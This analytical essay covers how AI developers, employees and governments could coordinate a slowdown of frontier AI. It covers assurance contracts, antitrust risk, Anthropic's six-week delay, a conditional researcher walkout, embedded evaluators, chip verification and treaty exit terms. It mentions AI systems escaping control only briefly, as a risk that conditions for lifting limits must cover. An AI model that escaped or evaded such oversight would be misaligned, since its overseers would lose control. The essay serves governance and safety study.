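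The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy depends on rivals in a different way. If Anthropic is ahead and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, it must delay development until it can make that case or loses its lead. The clause does not require others to delay first, because it applies only to the leader. If every developer adopted the same clause, the longest required delay would shrink as the race got closer. A company two months ahead would have to delay for at most two months, its rivals would not have to delay, and if two companies were tied for the lead, no company would have to delay.

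The document that all five developers have signed is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Musk. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

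1. internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release
2. an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord in detail but mentions no trigger, participation threshold or limit on the pace of development. The accord hardly needs a threshold, because a company benefits from monitoring its own models whether or not its rivals do the same, and monitoring is a small burden compared with missing a training run. The Paris Agreement is similar in this respect.

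Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The part most likely to lead to further action is a promise to meet regularly and update safety standards. All the parties whose signatures a slowdown contract would need will therefore meet from time to time, along with their main chip supplier, though this doesn't settle what they may lawfully agree to there.

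### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade in the United States. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, but a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal whatever the reason for them. A contract in which five rival AI companies promise to produce new models less often looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

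The companies would reply that they were protecting the public. American engineers defended a rule against bidding on price similarly in the 1970s, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, holding that nobody can justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Competitors may still set safety standards together in many cases. A contract that barred signers from training a model further until it passed a specified test would be easier to defend as a standard than one that required six months between training runs, though much harder to check.

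Anyone who loses money through an agreement that violates antitrust law can sue for three times the loss. In an invented example, 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court decides that a six-month slowdown cost them a tenth of what they paid. The loss would be $240 million and the damages $720 million, all of which the plaintiffs could collect from any one signer. The Justice Department can also prosecute agreements to limit output as crimes.

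On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Hassabis answered Amodei's essay the same day it appeared, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint traces the alleged coordination to the July employee statement. There appears to have been no ruling by early December.

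On the public record, the claim that the four companies had an agreement looks weak, because none of them promised the others a slower schedule. Their statements were too vague to be much of a restraint, and that vagueness is now their best defence. An assurance contract would remove that defence by giving the plaintiffs a signed and dated agreement.

The plaintiffs object to what Huamani quotes as "collective restraint" in place of "individual accountability". They don't object to a company that slows down by itself. According to Fortune, they also don't object to companies that ask for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law.

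Amodei had anticipated the problem in his September essay, which asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption before starting on safety work. They can both be right, since Altman was talking about things OpenAI can do alone, such as writing a safety case before a training run. But neither man addressed a contract. A waiver for safety conversations wouldn't allow companies to agree on a pace, and subscribers could still sue even if the Justice Department promised not to. Only Congress can take away subscribers' right to sue.

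Regulators could publish guidance without waiting for Congress. Such guidance would help companies that want to compare test results or share a warning, but it would be a weak basis for signing a contract that might cost them hundreds of millions of dollars in court.

Antitrust law also hinders the remedy that worked best in the Montreal Protocol, penalising those who stayed out. If the five developers persuaded Nvidia to stop selling chips to companies that refused to sign, the refusers could sue over a group boycott and would have a stronger case than the subscribers. Governments can restrict trade with outsiders, but companies that do the same to a competitor take a much larger legal risk than they would by slowing down.

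### Letting the government hold the trigger

A slowdown ordered by the government would avoid most of the antitrust risk, because companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with each other. The order would need to be based on a statute. White House encouragement would not be enough, since the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal approval from officials did not protect oil companies that had coordinated to raise prices.

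An old law, the Defense Production Act, might serve. It allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies when he finds a threat to national defence, and companies that follow the agreed rules get a defence against antitrust claims. An assurance contract under the act could keep its threshold and deadline, with officials supervising the meetings. But the president would have to want such an agreement, and Fortune reported that Trump has rejected the companies' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

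A new law could go further and set a pace for every American developer. This would make an assurance contract unnecessary, because all the companies would start on the same day, free riding would be illegal, and no company could block the slowdown by refusing to sign. Alaga and Schuett included a legal requirement among their four versions, and Amodei now wants legislation that contains both a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves and a way to pace frontier development.

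AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that it may be better to pursue serious domestic regulation before international coordination, which reverses the order in the group's earlier plan. The group defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. A domestic law could still include a participation threshold. Congress could set a modest limit that applied immediately and a stricter one that took effect only when the president certified that China had adopted the same limit.

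The drawback is that everything then depends on one government. Amodei's outline came two months after the accord, whose signatories said only that it "may make sense" to turn their commitments into law over time. Companies that sincerely wanted a slowdown this winter could not get one from Congress and would have to see how far they could go separately.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Separate pledges are lawful as long as each company decides independently. "We will wait six weeks before our next run" is safe. "We will wait six weeks if OpenAI does" protects the company from pausing alone, but it is more doubtful legally because it invites a rival to join a plan. In 1939 the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among film distributors who had each received a letter proposing the same restrictions, knew that the others had received it, and went along. A chief executive's public essay asking competitors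 to slow down could look rather similar if they then did.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a delay without any such condition. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security around its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams advancing the frontier to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Smaller-scale research continued.

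Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. That may be true for Anthropic, since six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month gap with a rival, but the effect on the world is probably much smaller.

A delay improves safety much more as a joint commitment, because safety depends on when the first developer reaches a dangerous level of capability. If Anthropic would have been first by ten days and it alone waits six weeks, the runner-up gets there first, only ten days later than Anthropic would have. If Anthropic would have been second, its delay doesn't change the date. Research that continues during the delay reduces any gain further. If all five developers wait, the date could move back by up to the full 42 days, unless a Chinese developer gets there first.

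The delay is still better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than anything its leaders wrote in September. Marcus had suspected that the company wanted people to discuss a slowdown it didn't mean to carry out, and it has now carried out a small one at its own expense. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself, announced it after it had begun, and might have had other reasons for not being ready in November. Outside evaluators with access to the company's plans could determine whether it did, and their findings would be worth publishing.

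Amodei thinks good practices often spread between AI companies without any agreement, a process he calls the Race to the Top. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that after a few such messages those companies "become much more interested". A delay seems less likely to spread this way than a safety team or a publication policy. A rival can copy those while training as fast as before, but it gains six weeks by ignoring a delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also argues that the strategy requires Anthropic to race towards superintelligence itself, which pushes others to race too.

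Slowing down in small steps might work better than only setting an example. Instead of committing to a six-month slowdown, a company could wait six weeks, see whether its rivals do something similar, and then decide about the next six. If they don't, it has lost six weeks instead of six months. Nobody has to promise anything, and American law generally allows companies to watch and match each other as long as they haven't agreed to do so. But this is slow, and each company has to guess why the others are waiting. Anthropic has taken its first step, and if no rival follows by the spring, a second one will be harder to justify to investors.

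### A walkout that starts only if enough people join

Employees could also try to slow their companies down, with or without the companies' consent. The July statement showed that many are worried, but signing it did not commit them to anything.

A proposal from May 2026 would begin with a survey of what researchers would be prepared to do, and under what circumstances. Willing researchers would then sign a confidential pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for at least *K* months once *N* people at each frontier company had signed. They could take leave, walk out, or keep coming to work but refuse to do anything except safety work. A website would publish the number of signers at each company under labels such as "Org. A", so that everybody could see how close the pledge was to taking effect without learning which company had the most signers.

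The idea came partly from biologists who agreed to stop working towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. Their decision was easier because mirror organisms did not exist yet and nobody was earning billions from them.

The pledge addresses a worried researcher's fear of refusing alone. A company can easily replace or dismiss one person who refuses to work on a new model, and release the model anyway. If 300 refuse on the same day, the company has to negotiate. The threshold may also be reachable. With seven companies and *N* set at 100, the pledge would need 700 people, about half as many as had signed the July statement by September, though those 700 would be risking their jobs.

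#### Who is counted, and who dares to sign

The organisers must verify where signers work, because otherwise pranksters, or a company that wanted its rivals' staff to walk out, could trigger the walkout with invented names. The obvious check is to email signers at work, but employers can read those messages. The proposal's author knew of no way to verify employment without some risk. Signers would also have to withdraw when they changed jobs, or the count would include people who no longer did the work they had pledged to stop. Even the opening survey would probably need a university or similar partner, because an ethics board would want to know how the organisers protected people's answers.

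The most obvious risk to employees is dismissal. American labour law protects many stoppages over pay and working conditions, but its protection is less certain for employees who stop work because a product might endanger the public. The risk is worse for foreigners. Someone on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled workers, has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor. About two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States were educated abroad, mostly in China and India. Many have since become citizens or permanent residents, but the rest could lose their right to stay in the country, and a large participation threshold would not protect them from that.

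The list of companies includes Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If every company must reach *N*, the pledge shares a problem with the test ban treaty, because the staff of any one company can prevent it from taking effect by not signing. Suppose the chance of reaching *N* is 80 per cent at each of the five American companies and 20 per cent at each of the two Chinese ones, where employees might attract their government's attention by organising. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of meeting the trigger is about 1 per cent. Leaving out the Chinese companies raises it to about 33 per cent, but some American researchers may be unwilling to stop while DeepSeek continues.

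No court would enforce the pledge, and signers would not put down a deposit. The Free State Project had the same weakness, and most of its signers failed to move in time. This would be especially awkward on the morning after the trigger, when each signer would have to decide whether to stay at home without knowing how many others would, the very uncertainty the pledge was supposed to remove. A meeting of the signers at each company shortly before the start might help, but they would lose their anonymity.

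Some researchers would refuse to sign for reasons unrelated to assurance. They may think that their own work is harmless or that the benefits of advanced AI outweigh the risks, and a threshold can't change their minds. The proposal's author suggests that a pledge that failed to attract signers would at least strengthen the case for regulation, by showing that the industry's own staff won't restrain it. But a company could cite the same low count as evidence that its researchers aren't very worried.

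#### Would a walkout still slow anything down?

One objection to the proposal is that progress now depends more on chips, data and experiments than on people. A rough estimate of a walkout's effect is the share of staff who leave multiplied by the share of progress that depends on staff. If a fifth of the researchers leave for six months and half of progress depends on them, the work slows by a tenth and the company loses about 18 days. If only a fifth of progress depends on them, it loses about a week. A few people contribute much more than the average, so a walkout by 50 of them could cause a longer delay. The proposal's author replied that the companies still need their researchers, but conceded that a walkout may not be able to have a major effect for much longer. The people who signed the July statement thought their employers might be close to automating AI research. If they are right,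 a walkout becomes less effective with every model they help to build.

Companies whose staff kept working would also catch up quickly. In the spring of 2026, the best model scored 160 on a capabilities index and Meta's best scored 155. The leading models were gaining about 13.6 points a year, so Meta was four to five months behind. If only OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped work for a year, Meta would have taken the lead well before the year ended.

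The mildest version of the pledge, in which people come to work but do only safety research, looks the most practical. It spares them the visa problem unless the company dismisses them, and it is a demand that managers could accept. Anthropic's decision to move more than 100 of its technical staff in November suggests that at least one employer can accept such a change. Employees elsewhere could ask for the same transfer and offer to move together once enough colleagues had agreed.

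## After the trigger: checking, outsiders and exit

Once enough parties have joined an agreement, their duties begin, but their chips keep training models until someone reassigns them. The members still have to stop training at about the same time and be able to check that the others have stopped. They also have to keep preferring the agreement to the race, even if outsiders catch up or their own prospects in the race improve.

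Developers could rush to finish work before a joint halt, because treaties usually take effect some time after the last ratification they need. The gap was 30 days for the Paris Agreement and 90 for the Kyoto Protocol. AI Futures warns that companies facing a halt might generate training data early and save it for later. A short gap would help, and so would having outside evaluators in place before it starts.

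### What evaluators can see inside a company

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise about pace and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes station in banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they should hold no equity in the company they assess and come to understand its systems about as well as the company does.

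METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, has tried this at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

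That range is too wide for enforcing a speed limit. Suppose an agreement let companies improve their models at up to 1.5 times the earlier rate. METR's best estimate would put Anthropic in breach, but the low end of its range would not. The start of a large training run is much easier to detect, because an evaluator with enough access can see what the chips are doing. An agreement that relies on evaluators should therefore limit things they can observe directly. AI Futures suggests, for example, that companies should spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving outside customers.

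Rivals would also have to trust the evaluators' conclusions without seeing all the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That concern is reasonable, but an assurance contract would have to convince those developers. They might be satisfied if the same evaluators worked in every company and could publish a verdict that no company could redact.

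A company and its evaluators can also disagree about whether its models have crossed a threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If that threshold had been the trigger for a slowdown, someone would have had to decide whether the slowdown had begun.

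### What one government can see of another

AI Futures thinks embedded auditors backed by law would be enough within one country. They would be less reliable between countries, because the United States and China would have trouble agreeing on which auditors to admit, and a government has more ways than a company to tamper with equipment or hide a data centre. Proposals for international checks therefore concentrate on chips.

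New chips are the easiest to track. Scher (2025) guessed in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories make the main processors for all the leading AI chips, so inspectors could record what leaves each one. Chips already in use are harder to find, especially in small numbers. One H100 draws about as much electricity as an average home. Other governments would probably notice a data centre with 50,000 of them, which uses as much as a town, but sixteen use only as much as a row of houses.

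Scher and colleagues would require states to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored sites. To find these clusters, they would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers, who could claim asylum in other member countries. They estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in three years, work that needs 16 chips today would need less than one, and inspectors could not find every chip. This is one reason their agreement would also ban research into better training methods.

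If one member suspected another of hiding a data centre, it could ask for an inspection. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search anyone who left in the meantime. But the agreement's governing council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could use its seat to block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. An AI agreement should probably copy that rule, or data centres could lead to a dispute like the one over Lop Nur.

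Even inside a data centre, inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden training without learning military or commercial secrets. A report from the summer of 2026 by IFP, an American think tank, lists four ways to do this:

- Meters attached to the building's equipment could record power use and other signs of what the chips are doing.
- Secure components in the chips could report on their own use.
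- Inspectors could rerun a small sample of the work to see whether it matches what the owner declared.
- A trusted AI system could read the secret records, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

Rerunning samples of a country's declared work could be an effective way to detect forbidden training. Suppose 2 per cent of that work is forbidden training in disguise. If inspectors rerun 100 samples chosen at random, the chance that they miss all of it is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent. But inspectors can only sample work on chips they know about. AI Futures calls the other chips "dark compute", and IFP expects that intelligence agencies would have to look for them.

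| Method | What it can show today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Whether a large run has started, and roughly how fast models are improving | A common measure of pace, and verdicts that companies can't redact |
| Chip registers | Where most new chips go | Smuggled chips and small clusters |
| Remote sensing | Where the largest data centres are | What their chips are doing |
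| Inspections | What equipment is at a site, if its government lets inspectors in | A right of entry that the inspected country can't veto |
| Technical checks on chip use | Very little | Tested equipment that a hostile owner can't deceive |

IFP reports that none of its four verification methods is mature and that barely 50 people in the world work on them. It proposes a contest in which teams run small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching other teams that cheat. Until such tools work, governments could verify a complete shutdown of large data centres much more easily than a moderate slowdown, though they are more likely to accept a moderate slowdown.

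### Can members hold outsiders back?

A member of MIRI's technical governance team, which wrote the draft superintelligence agreement, argues that a coalition could restrain countries that refuse to join. The argument depends on how few companies can make advanced AI chips. The supply chain relies on TSMC, the American firms (mainly Nvidia) that design most of the chips, and the Dutch company ASML, the only builder of the machines that print the finest circuits. Two Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the memory these chips use.

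If the members stopped selling chips and chipmaking machines to outsiders, few countries could build a large data centre. Outsiders couldn't rent computing power from members instead, because inspectors would monitor the members' data centres. The members would also forbid their citizens to fund or assist banned research abroad, and could ban imports of outsiders' AI services. A country that joined would get access to monitored compute for permitted uses, and poorer countries would get help with the cost.

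This would probably work against a country with few chips and no chip industry. But MIRI assumes that China has joined. China already makes AI chips and is trying to replicate each step of the supply chain, though MIRI considers its progress slow. If it stayed out, it could catch up with countries that had halted even with weaker chips, because their models would no longer be improving. MIRI also expects outsiders' chips to wear out and become obsolete, but the draft agreement would slow obsolescence by banning research into more efficient chips.

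AI Futures estimates that if the United States halted alone, China would need about a year to catch up. China is now perhaps four to eight months behind, but catching up would take longer than that because much of its progress comes from American models and methods. Tighter chip controls might delay China further, but they seem unlikely to make a halt of several decades safe without China's participation.

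Denying China chips could also make it less willing to join an agreement. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China while keeping its export controls, and Mowshowitz supports three chip-control bills. IFP recommends both talks and tighter controls, partly because a larger lead would give the United States more leverage. Whether a larger lead does so depends on what happens to the controls if China signs.

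Suppose joining an agreement is worth 4 to a government and staying out is worth 6. If the members deny it chips only while it stays out, and this lowers the value of staying out by 3, staying out is worth 3 and it does better to join. If they deny it chips whether or not it joins, joining is worth 1 and staying out is worth 3, so it stays out. Now suppose it builds its own chip industry, so that being denied chips lowers the value by only 1. Staying out is then worth 5, so it would stay out even if the members offered to lift the controls when it joined.

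There is no agreement China could join to escape the existing American chip controls, so they give it a reason to make its own chips but no reason to slow down. China may also suspect that a slowdown is meant to keep it in second place. Outsiders can only guess how much this matters to its leaders, but a coalition could reduce the problem by offering to sell China chips for data centres that inspectors monitor. The restriction would then work more like the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, which a country could avoid by joining.

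Scher and colleagues would allow members to use force as a last resort. If sanctions failed, members could sabotage a project to build superintelligence, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, whether or not the country responsible had joined. Members would agree in advance not to treat this as aggression, but outsiders would not have agreed to that. The threat might deter a small country, but it would be much less credible and far more dangerous against China, which has nuclear weapons.

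### Leaving without bringing everyone down

Members may come to regret an agreement, so the terms for leaving affect who joins. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports a survey of earlier treaties, which found none that set out the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. They mostly specify how one country can leave.

| Arrangement | How long it lasts | Notice to leave | What happens to the leaver | What happens to the others |
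|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence agreement | No time limit | 12 months | Gives up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | Remain bound |
| Finke's proposal | Five years, then new terms, a two-year extension or an end | 4 months | Free of the limits | Remain bound unless they also leave |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | At least 14 years | Two years | Free of the limits | Also free, because the treaty ends |

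Finke would let a country leave only because of extraordinary events, and only with four months' notice. He based that period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If an outsider suddenly obtained enough chips to rival the members, the members would need to be free to respond before the outsider finished building its data centre. About seven in ten of the 86 agreements in a study he cites require longer notice.

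Scher and colleagues chose 12 months for a different reason, to protect the remaining members from the one that leaves. During that year, the departing country would have to show that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. If it started such a project later, it would still be subject to sanctions and force. But a country that believes its supreme interests are at stake is unlikely to hand over its best chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres to let either permanently shut down the other's chips. Both governments would have to trust that nobody would use the switches in a crisis or steal control of them.

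The two notice periods could be combined. A country leaving for its own reasons would give a year's notice, but if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was close to catching up, all members could suspend the limits within four months.

#### A clause that ends everyone's duties

An AI agreement could include a lapse clause like the OECD tax convention's, and end everyone's duties if participation fell below the original threshold.

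If each outsider in the ten-party example lowers each member's payoff by 1, eight members get 1.5 each but seven would get −0.5, so the threshold is eight. If one of the eight leaves and there is no lapse clause, the other seven lose 0.5 each until they can leave too. With the clause, they return to racing at once and get 0. A cautious party can therefore sign without fearing that it will have to keep slowing down while a rival speeds up.

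The clause also discourages free riding, because a party that leaves gets 0 instead of the 1.5 it gets by staying. Without the clause, it could leave and get 7 as long as the others continued. But if one member makes a breakthrough and now values an open race at 2, it will leave, and the other seven will lose an agreement they all wanted to keep.

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and any of the five could end it for all of them by giving notice. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934, and the treaty expired two years later.

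A ninth member would protect the agreement against a single departure, but it would also bring back the temptation to free-ride. Each of the nine would get 3.5, while a member that left would get 8, because the other eight would still find it worth continuing. Keeping all nine would therefore require a penalty for leaving of more than 4.5. Drafters could also suspend the duties for a couple of months before ending them, so that the remaining members had time to persuade the departing member to return or find a replacement. If the United States and China were both indispensable, however, the departure of either would end the slowdown regardless of the agreement's terms.

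#### Conditions for relaxing the limits

An agreement also needs a way to end once it has served its purpose. Finke assumes a cap on training compute that rises in steps as members meet conditions for relaxing it, and he finds problems with each condition he considers. A panel of experts might weigh the risks differently from the governments. A period without AI accidents would be easy to measure, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause one. Members could agree to raise the cap once they had set up a joint international AI project, but any country whose participation was required could keep the cap in place by refusing to join.

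Finke therefore recommends that the cap apply for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions, which would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The cap could then start before anyone had settled the hardest question, but developers would know when it might end and could prepare for it. AI Futures worries that members would build up large stocks of chips during a long slowdown, so that progress would be extremely fast if the agreement collapsed.

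### Starting before the treaty does

The Montreal, Kyoto and Paris agreements took between 11 and 86 months to enter into force after governments adopted them, and Paris was the fastest. According to IFP, AI's abilities in cyberattack and defence double roughly every five months, so they would grow more than fourfold in 11 months. Chinese and freely downloadable models are about eight months behind the best American ones. Even if an AI treaty entered into force as quickly as Paris did, those models could by then have matched the best American models available when it was adopted.

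States can avoid some of this delay by applying a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 could enter into force only after governments with 85 per cent of the founding countries' foreign trade had accepted it. It never reached that threshold, but governments applied it provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

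Provisional application has two drawbacks for AI. Governments applied most of the trade agreement's rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, and an AI treaty applied on the same terms might not slow companies in a country with no law limiting training. A state can also usually end provisional application by announcing that it does not intend to join. This easy exit makes provisional application easier to accept but a weak basis for giving up a lead. The United States and China could still use it until both had ratified, starting reports, inspections and a modest slowdown on the same day.

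#### Slowing down two weeks at a time

Developers could also slow down together in steps much smaller than Anthropic's six weeks. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a LessWrong post, proposes a minimum gap between each company's major releases. The gap would grow by two weeks after every release, up to perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. If a company broke the agreement, the others could shorten their gaps again.

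If a company now releases a major model every six weeks, the next gaps between its releases would be 8, 10, 12 and 14 weeks. It would release four models in the first 44 weeks instead of seven, and would reach a 24-week gap after about two years and nine months. At each step, a company that kept its word while a rival did not would lose only about two weeks more. Everyone can see release dates, so the companies would not need inspectors to check them.

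The weakness is that a company could release models less often while training as fast as before, and use its unreleased models to build better ones. Amodei's proposed "speed limit" would address this by making a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Evaluators inside the company would have to check compliance, because nobody outside can see when it starts using a model for research.

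*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports AI Futures Project estimates of how much time such measures would gain. If the wait of 60 to 90 days before using new models in research applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait each time would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run, with research continuing, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a repeated wait before using new models in research gains more time than a single delay to training.

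#### Limits at home first

A government can limit its own companies without waiting for any other country to ratify. AI Futures thinks the United States could begin almost immediately with a temporary halt, then let training resume under one of several limits. Companies might have to use 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, leaving 5 per cent for developing more capable models. Or they might be barred from using models less than nine months old to help with AI research. The government could tighten the limits if China adopted similar ones and relax them if China sped up.

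An American slowdown might also slow China, because Chinese developers would have less capable American models to imitate and fewer new methods to steal. American companies' security is too weak to keep out a determined government, so China might soon steal a breakthrough made at full speed. If American companies used the slowdown to improve security, they might end up with a larger lead.

American officials would also gain experience with auditors, reporting rules and compute measurement, all of which a treaty would need. IFP suggests using the existing American dialogue with China to prepare ways of checking an agreement before either side decides to make one. Scher and colleagues describe a similar path in which the two countries first exchange confidential information about their data centres and give notice of large training runs, and only later accept limits.

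Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland takes this to mean that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. Lifland disagrees, because he believes that reducing the risks that far would require slowing down for many years, longer than any American lead would allow. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

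If AI Futures is right about the size of the American lead, American companies would have about a year before China caught up. The Paris Agreement took nearly that long to enter into force after governments had agreed on its text. Governments have not yet agreed on the text of an AI treaty, and some of the tools for checking compliance have not been built. Governments that want limits at home to lead to limits abroad would have to start negotiating a treaty and testing those tools before the year began.
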